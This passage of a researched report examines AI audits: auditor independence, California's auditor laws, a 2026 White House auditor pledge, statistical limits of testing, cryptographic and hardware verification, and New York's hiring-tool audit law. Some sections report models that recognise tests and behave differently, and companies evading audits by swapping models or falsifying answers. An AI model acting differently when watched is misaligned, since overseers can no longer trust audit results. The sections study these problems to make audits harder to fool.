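| Ban on selling other services | Removes the hope of consulting fees | The auditor still wants to keep the audit contract |
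| Assignment by a regulator, with central payment | Stops the auditee from rewarding leniency | The regulator may choose badly or come under pressure |
| Auditor liability | Makes a negligent opinion expensive | The auditor may narrow the opinion or refuse to give one |

Accreditation is the most common of these. Raji and colleagues compared audit systems in other fields, including organic food, children's products and company accounts. Wherever the auditee chose and paid a third-party auditor, the auditor needed some form of accreditation. Accreditation sets a minimum qualification more than it guards against leniency, since Arthur Andersen's accountants were also licensed.

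Raji and colleagues recommend an oversight board for AI audits, modelled on the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). It could set standards, discipline auditors and stop them from selling other services to the organisations they audit. Raji and colleagues cite research that found that auditors subject to PCAOB inspection did better work than those it was not allowed to inspect. The new board's inspectors would need to see the auditors' files, including material that AI developers consider secret.

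Liability works best where the criteria are clear. An auditor who miscalculates an impact ratio has made a mistake that a court can recognise. But if the question is whether a platform has done enough about systemic risks, the threat of a lawsuit may just lead auditors to withhold an opinion. Albert suspected that fear of liability was one reason auditors under the Digital Services Act gave no opinion on matters the Commission was investigating.

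Having a regulator assign auditors is the most direct remedy, and Raji and colleagues see significant benefits in it. However, an auditor can be only as independent as the body that assigns it. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff at the US government's centre for AI safety, an independent division of the Commerce Department, were informally answering to an office of the White House. If such a centre assigned auditors, a company might expect a lenient or harsh one depending on whether the government favoured it. Choosing auditors at random from a list of accredited specialists would leave less room for such favouritism.

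For narrow, compulsory audits, the Gujarat approach of assigning auditors, paying them centrally and rechecking their work looks like the best choice. For frontier developers, an oversight board is probably the better starting point because it does not need many interchangeable auditors.

### California's two laws

In September 2026 California enacted two laws on AI auditors, both of which let a company choose and pay its own auditor. The first, described in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates a public register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit", which assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct to the state, which can remove the auditor from the register.

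Under AB 1405, a registered auditor must not have a financial, business or employment relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Reasonable payment for the audit does not by itself count as such a relationship. Auditors also may not evaluate their own work, so a firm that designed a company's bias controls could not later audit them. The law has no general ban on selling other services, so a firm could advise the same company on an unrelated product unless the relationship would reasonably be expected to affect its judgement.

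The audit report must describe anything within the scope that the auditor did not assess, and any material gaps in the evidence or access. If HireVue's customers had received such a list, they would have found it harder to mistake the audit for a broader one. But the law only requires the auditor to give the report to the auditee, which does not have to publish it. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's rules on reports and independence instead.

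The second law, described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), creates a higher status, "independent verification organization", for auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. A state agency has until 1 January 2028 to set the criteria. These organisations may charge the companies they assess reasonable market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result. They must also report each year any funding changes relevant to their independence.

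Both bills changed a good deal on the way through the legislature.

| Subject | Earlier version | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor takes a job with the auditee (AB 1405) | Banned for 12 months after the audit | Individuals may not seek or accept a job while they are working on the audit |
| Auditor used to work for the auditee (AB 1405) | No audit if the auditee had employed the auditor in the previous 12 months | The 12-month rule covers only individuals who had a material role in what the audit examines |
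| Auditor's published procedure (AB 1405) | Detailed enough for others to check it against industry standards | References to the standards used, and the basis for any claims of accuracy |
| Who sets standards (SB 813) | A new seven-member commission | No commission; the agency draws on existing standards |
| Effect in court (SB 813) | Immunity for harm from certified AI, later reduced to a presumption of reasonable care | An audit is relevant evidence but does not settle the case |

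Removing the ban on later employment weakens AB 1405, because an auditor who hopes to work for a developer can audit it leniently and apply for a job there as soon as the audit ends. The narrower rule on past employment is easier to defend, because so few people understand frontier models that excluding everyone who had recently worked for a developer, in any job, could remove some of the best auditors.

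SB 813 at first gave civil immunity for harm caused by an AI model that a private body had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025). Dropping that immunity improved the bill. Developers would have had a strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier, because a certificate could have defeated an injured person's claim.

Losing the commission matters more for the quality of audits. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), the commission would have included the attorney general and representatives of AI companies, academia, workers and civil society. It would have written one standard for legal compliance and a more demanding one for safety. Without it, the agency can judge whether an auditor is competent, but California still lacks a common standard for what a safe system must achieve.

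Demand for the new auditors is also uncertain. The committee noted in July 2026 that California had not enacted a requirement for independent AI audits. SB 813 does not require companies to have an audit, and the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, describes the framework as voluntary. The two laws could still be useful if California later makes audits compulsory, because the state would already have a register and criteria for specialist auditors.

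### The pledge to hire auditors by the end of 2026

The main national commitment is a voluntary accord that technology companies reached with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The companies agreed to work with "independent auditors" to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described several layers of oversight, starting with internal reviews, in The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'* (2026). The companies' boards would independently review the auditors' reports.

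The accord set no dates, but on 3 December six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) agreed on some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force. Each promised to set up its own safety monitoring team and hire an outside auditor before the end of the year, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum internal standards for their controls, and they will "aim" to have an independent committee of each board review compliance.

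The companies hire the auditors themselves. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline. The published commitments also do not settle what access the auditors will get, what level of assurance they will give or whether the public will see their reports.

The order of the deadlines is also odd, because the auditors are due a month before the internal standards and so may have few fixed criteria to apply at first. Under the accord's broader test, a system passes if it works as its designers intended, so the auditee sets the standard. For example, a chatbot designed to keep lonely people talking for hours would pass if it did so.

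Hiring an auditor is still useful, particularly for a company that has not worked with one before. Each company could make its pledge much more credible by publishing the contract terms on scope, access, payment and publication when it names the auditor. Without those terms, the public will not be able to tell a demanding audit from one like HireVue's.

### Auditors placed inside developers

Some proposals aim to combine an internal auditor's access with an outsider's independence. In June 2026 Anthropic published a framework for regulating advanced AI, which the California Assembly committee's analysis quotes at length. The framework would require developers to engage an independent evaluator with no financial interest in the company. The evaluator would have access to the unredacted risk report and the most capable models, and would publish a review. It would have to protect confidential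 information, but could otherwise publish its concerns, including any about the developer's conduct during the review.

These terms would rule out the kind of control HireVue had over its audit. But the developer would still hire the evaluator, and could presumably choose a more lenient one next time.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which calls for legislation to put evaluators inside the companies. An auditor on the premises could follow a decision as the company makes it, instead of reconstructing it months later from documents. The auditor would also be more likely to hear about a model the company uses internally but has never announced.

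These evaluators are internal auditors, whatever their title, if the developer pays them and can dismiss them. If a government agency employs them instead, they are public inspectors, and the developer has much less power over their careers.

One precedent is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations its own inspectors at nuclear power plants, where they can watch daily operations. Inspectors in this position may grow too close to the people they inspect. Raji and colleagues cite research on food safety in which frequent contact improved inspectors' expertise but made social pressure, and even bribery, more likely. The Commission therefore normally moves its resident inspectors after seven years at a site. Seven years would be far too long in AI, where staff and models change much faster, but an auditor who stayed only a few weeks might leave before learning which questions to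 ask.

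## Why a clean audit result can be wrong

An auditor with good access and no conflict of interest can still give a faulty system a clean result. The auditor may run too few tests or measure the wrong thing. The system may change after the audit, or the auditee may show the auditor a different system from the one its customers use.

### Too few tests

Suppose an auditor sends a chatbot 3,000 test prompts and finds no harmful answers. If the chatbot fails at a rate *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of *n* clean tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance at 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

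(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 / *n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 3,000 clean tests, this 95% upper bound is 3 / 3,000, or 0.1%. A chatbot with that failure rate and a million uses a day would fail about 1,000 times a day, yet still have about a 5% chance of passing all 3,000 tests.

The true rate may be far lower, or zero. But the auditor would need about 3 million clean tests to lower the bound to one failure a day, which is impractical if a person has to judge every answer. A 0.1% failure rate would be excellent for a chatbot whose failures are wrong opening hours for a shop, but unacceptable for one whose failures are encouraging suicide.

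The bound also depends on the tests being independent. If the 3,000 prompts are rewordings of 100 questions, and the chatbot treats all versions of a question alike, the auditor has effectively run 100 tests, and the bound is 3%.

The tests must also resemble real use. Suppose all the prompts are in English, but a tenth of the chatbot's uses are in other languages, where it fails 5% of the time. If it never fails in English, the audit will be clean, but the overall failure rate will be 0.5%, or 5,000 failures a day, which is five times the supposed upper bound. Adding more English prompts would make the result more misleading, because it would lower the bound without reducing the failures.

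### Small groups

An impact ratio can look reassuring just because a group is small. Suppose a hiring tool advances 500 of 1,000 men and 45% of the women, which gives women an impact ratio of 0.90. The table shows how the 95% confidence interval for that ratio depends on the number of women. The intervals are calculated with a standard approximation, which is rough for the smallest group.

| Women who applied | Women advanced | Impact ratio | 95% interval |
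|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9 | 0.90 | 0.55–1.47 |
| 200 | 90 | 0.90 | 0.76–1.06 |
| 2,000 | 900 | 0.90 | 0.83–0.97 |

With 20 women, the data are compatible with a tool that strongly favours either men or women. Each decision about a woman moves the ratio by 0.1, so if the tool had rejected two more women, the ratio would have been 0.70. The whole interval lies above 0.8 only with 2,000 women. The large number of men hardly reduces the uncertainty, because most of it comes from the smaller group.

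An auditor should therefore report the interval along with the ratio. With only 20 applicants, a ratio of 0.90 is not evidence that the tool is fair, and a ratio of 0.70 would not be strong evidence that it is unfair.

### Tests that measure something else

A test can be large and representative but still not measure the harm it is named for. For example, a chatbot's "safety score" might be the share of dangerous requests it refuses. A chatbot that refused every request, including harmless ones from patients about their medicines, would get a perfect score.

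Meta runs a public Ad Library, in which regulators and researchers can search for advertisements by keyword. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report about Japanese regulators who used the library to look for scams. According to Reuters, Meta tracked the regulators' search terms, repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the scam advertisements it found.

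Deleting those advertisements presumably protected some people, but a regulator who repeated the searches would have seen fewer scams whether or not Meta's users did. The searches measured how many scams regulators could find with certain words, which was a reasonable guide to the wider problem only until Meta started using the same words. A better measure would have been the share of scams among the advertisements that a sample of real users saw, which donated data could show.

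An auditor can check a measure by asking whether it could improve while the harm stayed the same. If so, the auditor needs a second measure that would reveal this. For the refusal test, that could be the share of harmless medical questions the chatbot answers.

### Changes after the audit

An audit describes a system at one point in time, and the system may change even during the audit. Godinot and colleagues mention a study of political polarisation on Facebook in 2020, during which the algorithm changed without notice. When this happens, researchers may not know which version their results describe.

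A small change after an audit can make a clean result wrong. If an employer raises a hiring tool's cutoff, the tool may exclude most of the women it used to advance, even though the model is the same. A tool audited on applicants from one city may also work badly when the employer starts recruiting abroad.

Because an audit result can become outdated, some laws require new audits or assessments, either on a schedule or after certain events. According to Cen and Alur's survey, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires a new impact assessment when the risk from data processing changes. Canadian federal institutions have to review their assessments on a schedule and also when the system changes.

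A yearly audit can catch changes that nobody reported, but a fault introduced the day after an audit may last a year. A rule that requires an audit after certain events can work much faster, but only if someone recognises that the event matters. The employer who raised the cutoff might consider it a routine adjustment. Using both makes sense, as does listing in advance the changes that require a new audit, such as a new model version, a different cutoff or a new group of users.

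Continuous monitoring checks a system's real decisions as it makes them. An employer could recalculate its impact ratios every week and notice the effect of the new cutoff within a month, even if nobody reported the change. Monitoring also avoids unrepresentative tests, because its data come from actual use.

However, frequent checks produce false alarms. If the employer compares 20 groups every week and uses a 5% significance test for each, it can expect about one false alarm a week even if the tool is unbiased. A stricter test would produce fewer false alarms but take longer to detect a real fault. The employer also needs someone with the time and authority to investigate, or its staff will learn to ignore the alarms.

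AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, are harder to monitor. Developers commonly use one model to review another's actions and written reasoning. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute report that many of the properties that make this review possible are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected. A developer's promise to monitor its agents is therefore not a good reason to audit them less.

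### When the audited system behaves differently

An organization may show its auditors a different system from the one it has deployed, either deliberately or because an engineer prepared the wrong version. The auditors' findings may then be accurate for the system they examined but not for the one in use.

Some AI models also detect when they are being tested. They may still behave as they would in ordinary use, but the auditor can no longer assume this.

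Anthropic's figures suggest that a model's suspicion that it is being tested sometimes affects what it does. The company examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2 during automated behavioural audits. In 43% of the transcripts, a judge concluded that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises the company for giving little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

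To interpret an audit, readers need an estimate of how much the model's behavior changes when it suspects a test. The results are still useful if the model is only slightly more careful when it suspects one, but a clean result has very little value if the model avoids serious misconduct only in tests.

Auditors have several technical ways to check that they are examining the deployed system. Most of these help much less when a model can detect that it is being tested, because even the deployed model may behave differently outside the audit.

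### Unannounced checks

An auditor who poses as an ordinary customer gets the same service as other customers if the company cannot tell them apart. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) presents such a check for companies that sell access to language models. A company might save money by answering with a cheaper model than advertised, or it might overcharge.

The company first publishes a cryptographic commitment to its model, which identifies one exact version without revealing its contents. The auditor then sends ordinary queries. After each answer, the auditor reveals who they are and asks the company to prove that the advertised model produced that answer.

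Guo and colleagues assume that a company that cheats to save money will do so on at least 10% of queries. If the auditor has a 1% chance of recognising a false answer, each query has a 0.1% chance of exposing the company, and 3,000 queries give a 95% chance of exposing it. This is the 3/*n* calculation in reverse. If the company cheated on only 0.1% of queries, the auditor would need about 300,000 queries for the same chance.

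In tests on four open models, the method slowed the normal service by 1% or less. Each proof took 400 to 900 times as long as the original answer, but the company only has to produce proofs for the auditor's queries. The detection rate per query was at least 42% when the researchers substituted a smaller model, and between 1.3% and 10.3% when they ran the same model with less precise arithmetic.

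These results are encouraging for detecting widespread substitution. However, the prototype produced its proofs inside a secure processor, so anyone relying on them would also have to trust the processor's maker. Even a perfect proof would show only that customers get the advertised model, which could itself be biased.

### Comparison with users' records

An auditor can also compare the answers a company gives during an audit with those its users received. Godinot and colleagues suggest including some cases for which the auditor already knows the real answer, for example from the company's public service. If the company answers one of these differently during the audit, the auditor has reason to suspect tampering.

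Including known cases in an audit works best when many of the answers are false. Suppose the auditor includes 50 known cases that the company cannot identify. If 5% of the audit answers are false, the auditor has a 92% chance of catching at least one. If 0.5% are false, the chance is only 22%. Even a few false answers can matter. In an audit of 200 men and 200 women, two false answers can change the measured gap by a percentage point.

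Godinot and colleagues therefore propose hiding the audit cases in a larger set. The company answers every case, and a cryptographic method lets the auditor retrieve some of the answers without revealing which ones. A dishonest company would then have to falsify a larger share of its answers to be confident of passing. In calculations for three datasets, this often roughly doubled the chance of detection.

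The doubling is probably optimistic. It assumes that a dishonest company would falsify enough answers to be fairly sure of passing, but the mathematics does not show that falsifying fewer would fail. Small groups are again a weak point. In a dataset where the smallest group made up about 8% of cases, the chance of detection stayed very low even with 50 known answers.

The cryptography adds a modest delay. Retrieving an answer took about 1 millisecond from a database of 128 kibibytes and 3.6 seconds from one of 8 gibibytes. The company also has to run its model on the extra cases, which takes little compute for a hiring tool but could take a lot for a large language model.

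Matching answers show that the company treated those cases the same way during the audit as in normal service. They are not evidence of how it treated users whose records the auditor does not have. Comparing audit answers with real use is still the most relevant of these safeguards for models that recognise tests, because it can reveal a difference in behaviour even when the audited model is the same as the one in service.

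### Cryptographic proofs

With a zero-knowledge proof, a company can show that a particular model produced an answer without revealing the model. The company first commits to the model, as in the method of Guo and colleagues, and then produces a proof for the answer, which the auditor or a user can check against the commitment. If the cryptography is sound, a company that secretly used another model could not produce a valid proof.

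The main obstacle is how much computing this takes. Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues (2026), in *zkComposer*, measured an existing system, zkGPT, on a machine with 192 processor cores. Producing a response of 64 tokens (words or parts of words) took 94.55 milliseconds, and proving it took 147.7 seconds, about 1,560 times as long. Their own method splits the proof into parts that a computer can work on at the same time, which made proving up to 6.84 times faster on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Even with the full improvement, the proof would take more than 200 times as long as the response.

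Such proofs are harder still to produce for larger models. *ZKTorch* (2025) notes that with earlier methods, proving a single answer from a model with 7 billion parameters could take hundreds of hours. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four vendors it looked at offered such proofs as a product. It considers the cost for the most capable models to be orders of magnitude too high for commercial use.

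Proofs are more practical for the small models that banks and employers often use. *FairZK* (2025) proves directly that a model meets a fairness standard, and in its own comparisons it was 96 to 161 times faster than an earlier system, *OATH* (2024). But *OATH* also covers the answers that real clients received, which could be worth the extra time if an auditor worries that a company might use a fair model only during the audit.

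A mathematically valid proof that a model passes an audit can still mislead. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) warns that a model which provably passes on a fixed set of audit data may do badly on new cases, and recommends test data that are independent of the model. A proof also cannot show that the company chose a sensible definition of fairness.

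A commitment without a proof is much easier to produce and still useful. If a company publishes a model's fingerprint on the day of the audit, an inspector who later gets access to the deployed model can check whether it is the same one. Auditors could reasonably ask for this now.

### Secure hardware

Some processors have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The chip also signs a statement of what software it has loaded. An outsider can check this signature, a process called remote attestation.

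*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses such hardware to link an audit result to the model that people later use. The developer loads the model into the protected area and the auditor loads the tests, both in encrypted form, so neither has to reveal its material to the other. The hardware runs the tests and publishes the result with the model's fingerprint. Users who later send a prompt receive a signed confirmation that the answer came from a model with that audit result.

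The prototype was slow and expensive. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $2.61 on a similar machine without the protection and $0.12 on a graphics chip (GPU), the usual hardware for AI. It also had to use a compressed model, which got 51.4% of questions right on a general knowledge test, while the uncompressed version got 58.9% right.

Newer hardware has greatly reduced the performance lost to the protection. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran language models on the same machine with and without it. The protected version handled about 1–3% less work with well-chosen settings and 30–40% less with standard software settings. For training models, the loss was 10–13%. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which probably benefits if the loss looks small, but they describe their settings in enough detail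 for others to repeat the measurements. They used a single machine with eight GPUs, so their figures may not apply to systems spread over many machines.

Asad and Grunseid did not test whether the protection works. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, observes that manufacturers have tended to favour speed over resistance to physical attacks. This is a serious concern for audits. The technology is usually meant to protect a customer's data from a cloud company, but in an audit the suspect may be the auditee, which often has the machines in its own building.

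A signed statement from a chip is also useful only if someone knows what it should contain. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) cites a Microsoft service that publishes a policy listing the approved versions of the model, its supporting software and its standing instructions. If the auditee keeps such a list for its own audit, it can approve a new version without telling the auditor, so someone else should keep it.

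*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) adds that trusted output from one chip may give auditors too little information about an AI system that runs on many. A company could prove what one group of machines was doing while another group ran a different model. To rule this out, the auditor would need a reliable inventory of the company's machines.

For most audits today, unannounced checks and a published fingerprint are probably the most practical options, because they need no special equipment. Secure hardware now adds little enough overhead to be worth using where a company already has suitable chips. Proving every answer won't be practical until proofs take far less computation.

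### From a disparity to a legal case

Even a sound audit that finds a disparity may not be enough to win a case. Chien, Zink and Chen (2025), in *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination*, examined 15 US lawsuits, complaints and regulatory actions over algorithms. They explain what courts generally look for in a disparate impact case, which does not require proof of intent:

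- The disparity is statistically significant, so chance is an unlikely explanation.
- It is also large enough to matter in practice.
- The practice under challenge caused it.

A result can meet one of the first two requirements but not the other. If a tool advances 50% of 100,000 men and 49% of 100,000 women, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the impact ratio is 0.98. A ratio of 0.70 looks much worse, but it could easily be due to chance if it comes from 20 women.

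Investigators often try to establish the cause of a disparity with regression analysis, which compares people who are alike in other relevant ways. New York's financial regulator used it after customers complained that the Apple Card discriminated against women. In 2021 it reported no evidence of unlawful discrimination. For each person who had complained, the bank could point to factors such as income, debts or credit score that explained its decision.

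The result of an analysis that adjusts for legitimate factors depends on which factors the investigators treat as legitimate. Tenants in Massachusetts sued SafeRent, a company that scores rental applicants, partly because it used credit scores. They argued that Black, Hispanic and low-income applicants are more likely to have poor credit histories, and that a poor history matters less when a housing voucher guarantees the rent. An analysis that adjusted for credit scores could have shown no disparity because it would have removed the effect the tenants objected to. SafeRent settled for $2.28 million in 2024 and agreed to change its scoring, so the case ended without a ruling on the argument. An auditor who expects this kind of dispute should report the disparity both with and without the adjustment.

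Even if the company shows the practice is a business necessity, the people suing can win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would serve the same purpose. Suppose a hiring tool predicts job performance correctly for 80% of applicants and has an impact ratio of 0.70. An auditor who finds another model with the same accuracy and a ratio of 0.90 has much stronger evidence than the 0.70 ratio alone would provide.

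Researchers have shown that equally accurate models can differ considerably in their disparities, which suggests that an equally accurate model with smaller disparities often exists. However, Chien and colleagues say there is no efficient way to search for such models systematically. An auditor would also normally need the company's data to build and test one, so an outside auditor may be able to prove a disparity without being able to prove that a better model exists.

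Regulators can also act on a company's conduct. The US Federal Trade Commission accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using face recognition that wrongly identified customers as shoplifters, particularly women and people of colour. Over five days, the system produced more than 900 alerts for a single stored image. The Commission's order banned the company from using the technology for five years. In such cases, alert logs and evidence of missing safeguards may be as useful as a comparison of error rates.

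Courts and regulators need to know which version of a system the evidence describes. An auditor should therefore keep the test inputs, outputs, dates and, where possible, the model's fingerprint, so that an expert for the other side can check the work. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that after an accident, the operator of a self-driving car could use their method to prove in court that the model driving the car was the one that had passed an audit. The court would still have to decide whether that audit had tested for the kind of situation that caused the accident.

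## Hiring software under different kinds of audit

Internal, contracted and outside auditors have all examined hiring software, as have public officials. Their conclusions differ mainly because they asked different questions. Most of the evidence comes from New York City, where Local Law 144 has required bias audits of some hiring tools since July 2023, and from three very different audits of one vendor, pymetrics.

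### What Local Law 144 requires

New York City's AI hiring law applies to private employers in the city, and to city agencies, that use an "automated employment decision tool" to help choose whom to hire or promote. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, lists three main duties. The employer must have an independent auditor carry out a bias audit of the tool every year. It must post a summary of the latest results on its website. It must also tell candidates that it will use the tool, what the tool assesses, and how to request a different selection process or an accommodation. The city can fine an employer up to $1,500 per violation per day.

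The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, such as Black women. The ratios compare selection rates if the tool selects candidates, or the share of each group that scored above the overall median if it scores them.

The median is a poor guide when an employer interviews only the top scorers. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each score above the median. The women's impact ratio is 1, and the employer could publish that figure and comply with the law. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and they are 16 men and 4 women, the selection rates are 16% and 4%, and the women's ratio is 0.25.

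Local Law 144 also sets no minimum ratio and does not require employers to act on a bad result, as Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing the Audits*. A tool with a ratio of 0.3 is as compliant as one with 0.95, provided the employer publishes the figure. A low ratio could still create legal problems for the employer under the city's anti-discrimination law, which a different agency enforces.

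The required audit therefore only has to test whether the tool favoured one sex or some racial groups in the data the auditor used. It does not have to cover age, disability or pregnancy, or show that the tool picks good employees. In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) prefer the term "disparate impact audit", because the audit measures one kind of bias against a few groups.

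### Choices left to the employer and the auditor

The employer decides whether the law covers its tool. Under the city's rules, the law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion from other factors, including human judgement.

A small change in how an employer weights its hiring criteria can determine whether the law applies. The law applies if the employer gives a tool's score 40% of the weight, an interview 35% and the CV 25%, but not if it gives the score 40% and the interview 60%, even though the tool and its scores are the same. People outside the company cannot easily check which weights its recruiters use.

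Auditors have some freedom over the data. They normally use records of real candidates, and they can combine records from several employers that use the same tool. If there are too few records for a statistically significant audit, auditors can use "test data", which the law defines only as data that are not historical. They can also leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

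### A stricter set of criteria

Lam and colleagues used Local Law 144 to show how their criterion audit works in practice. They wrote 14 criteria in three parts.

Eight criteria concern the disparate impact analysis. The company must define the tool, describe the data, say what counts as a positive outcome for a candidate, and report the impact ratios for all disadvantaged groups. It also has to defend its choices, such as calculating selection rates from interviews instead of hires. Its significance calculations must follow the federal Uniform Guidelines. Because the EEOC has voted to rescind the Guidelines' selection standards, auditors may now have to specify a test themselves.

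Three governance criteria require that someone at the company be accountable for the risk of bias, have defined duties and enough influence to change the product, and have carried out those duties before the audit. The last three criteria require a risk assessment that identifies the relevant risks of bias and evaluates them properly.

Local Law 144 does not require the governance or risk criteria. Lam and colleagues include them because they think a company's figures are unreliable unless it understands how its tool could cause bias. In one of their examples, a tool displays candidates over several pages, and recruiters are much more likely to contact those on the first page. A company that has not noticed this might measure only who appears anywhere in the results, and miss a disparity in who reaches the first page.

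These criteria make the calculation more trustworthy, but they do not set a minimum ratio either. They also put a careful auditor at a commercial disadvantage, because an employer that wants only to comply can hire a firm that asks for less. Lam and colleagues warn that little prevents auditors from making their audits as easy as possible to pass. Their own firm sells these audits and would benefit if stricter ones became the norm.

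### The search for published audits

Wright and colleagues searched systematically for the audit reports and candidate notices that employers are supposed to post. According to Gerchick and colleagues, Wright's team found only 13 different audit reports and 13 notices, many of them hard for a job seeker to find.

The small number of reports the search found does not establish that most employers were breaking the law. An employer with no audit on its website may not use a hiring tool, or may give the tool less weight than the interview, in which case the law does not apply. It may also rely entirely on a tool and ignore the law. An outsider cannot tell these cases apart from the website. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that the absence of an audit is not evidence of compliance or of a violation.

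The published results may also give too favourable a picture. Wright and colleagues collected 386 impact ratios, of which 96% were above 0.8. The tools may treat groups similarly, but an employer that sees a bad ratio before publication also has a strong reason to decide that the law does not cover its tool and leave the result unpublished.

The study showed that job seekers could find out very little about the tools that assess them. It did not establish how many employers were breaking the law or whether unpublished results were worse than the published ones.

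### What 116 audits contained

Gerchick and colleagues, two of whom work for the American Civil Liberties Union, searched for over a year and found 44 reports containing 116 audits, published between July 2023 and November 2024. The audits covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although more than 98% of them use applicant-tracking software, according to an industry report. This comparison is only suggestive, because the law does not cover all such software. The researchers knew of no central list of audits, and some employers had replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address.

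In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This may seem hard to reconcile with the 96% of ratios above 0.8 in the earlier study, but each audit reports many ratios. If an audit has 20 independent ratios and each has a 4% chance of being below 0.8, the chance that at least one is below is:

1 − 0.96²⁰ = 0.56, or 56%

A single low ratio in an audit is therefore weak evidence against a tool, particularly if the group is small. The pattern across audits is more informative. Low ratios appeared only in comparisons by race or by race and sex together, not in comparisons by sex alone.

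Many audits had basic faults. In 54% of all the audits, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest one, as the law requires. Auditors had different interpretations of which groups could serve as the comparison. In 62% of the audits, Gerchick and colleagues could not tell which job the tool was for.

The data were another problem. About 75% of the reports used historical data, 16% used test data, and the rest were unclear. One auditor used a random number generator to produce the test "scores", and another's test data gave every group the same selection rate, so neither audit could show how its tool treats real candidates.

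Even an audit based on real candidates may not describe the applicants of the employer that posts it, because auditors can combine several employers' data. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted reports on HireVue tools, and these reports appeared to include results from the same analyses. A candidate reading JetBlue's report could not tell how many of the people in it had applied to JetBlue.

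Some auditors and vendors still drew broad conclusions. One auditor reported that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of candidates. The researchers found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool.

The ACLU campaigns for stronger rules on hiring algorithms, so its two researchers had a reason to look hard for faults. But the team published its dataset and code, so others can check the counts. The study is good evidence about the quality of the published audits, but it could not establish whether any particular tool discriminated, because the researchers had only the documents.

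### Missing demographic data

The most serious fault was that auditors often did not know candidates' sex or race. Candidates can usually decline to give this information, and 83% of the audits reported missing data for at least some candidates. In several audits, data were missing for more than half of the candidates.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far this could change the results. Suppose that a group has *n* known candidates, of whom the tool selected *s*, and that *x* other candidates did not state their group. If all *x* belonged to this group, its true selection rate would lie between two limits:

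*s* / (*n* + *x*) ≤ selection rate ≤ (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*)

The lower limit assumes that the tool rejected all the unknown candidates, and the upper limit that it selected them all.

For example, a tool might select 50% of men and 45 of 100 women, so the published impact ratio for women is 0.90. Another 50 candidates did not state their sex. If all of them were women, the women's selection rate could be anywhere from 30% (45/150) to 63% (95/150). With the men's rate still at 50%, the ratio could then be anywhere from 0.60 to 1.27, so the data do not rule out a serious disparity in either direction.

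When Gerchick and colleagues applied this method to the audits, 70% of the impact ratios had a lower limit below 0.8. They accept that the missing candidates are unlikely to belong to a single group. When they assumed that the missing candidates had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%. Both percentages are shares of ratios that could be below 0.8 under the given assumption, not estimates of how many tools break the four-fifths rule.

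Auditors could narrow the range by reporting how many of the unknown candidates the tool selected, as Gerchick and colleagues recommend. If it selected 22 of the 50 in the example, the women's rate would be lowest, at 45/128 or 35%, if all 28 rejected candidates were women and none of the 22 selected were. It would be highest, at 67/122 or 55%, if only the 22 selected candidates were women. With the men's rate unchanged, the ratio would be between 0.70 and 1.10. That range is still wide, but reporting the number selected would take little work because auditors normally have it already. The law does not require them to publish it.

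### The Comptroller's audit of enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller's office, which audits public bodies, published an audit of how the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper reports that the office called the enforcement "ineffective".

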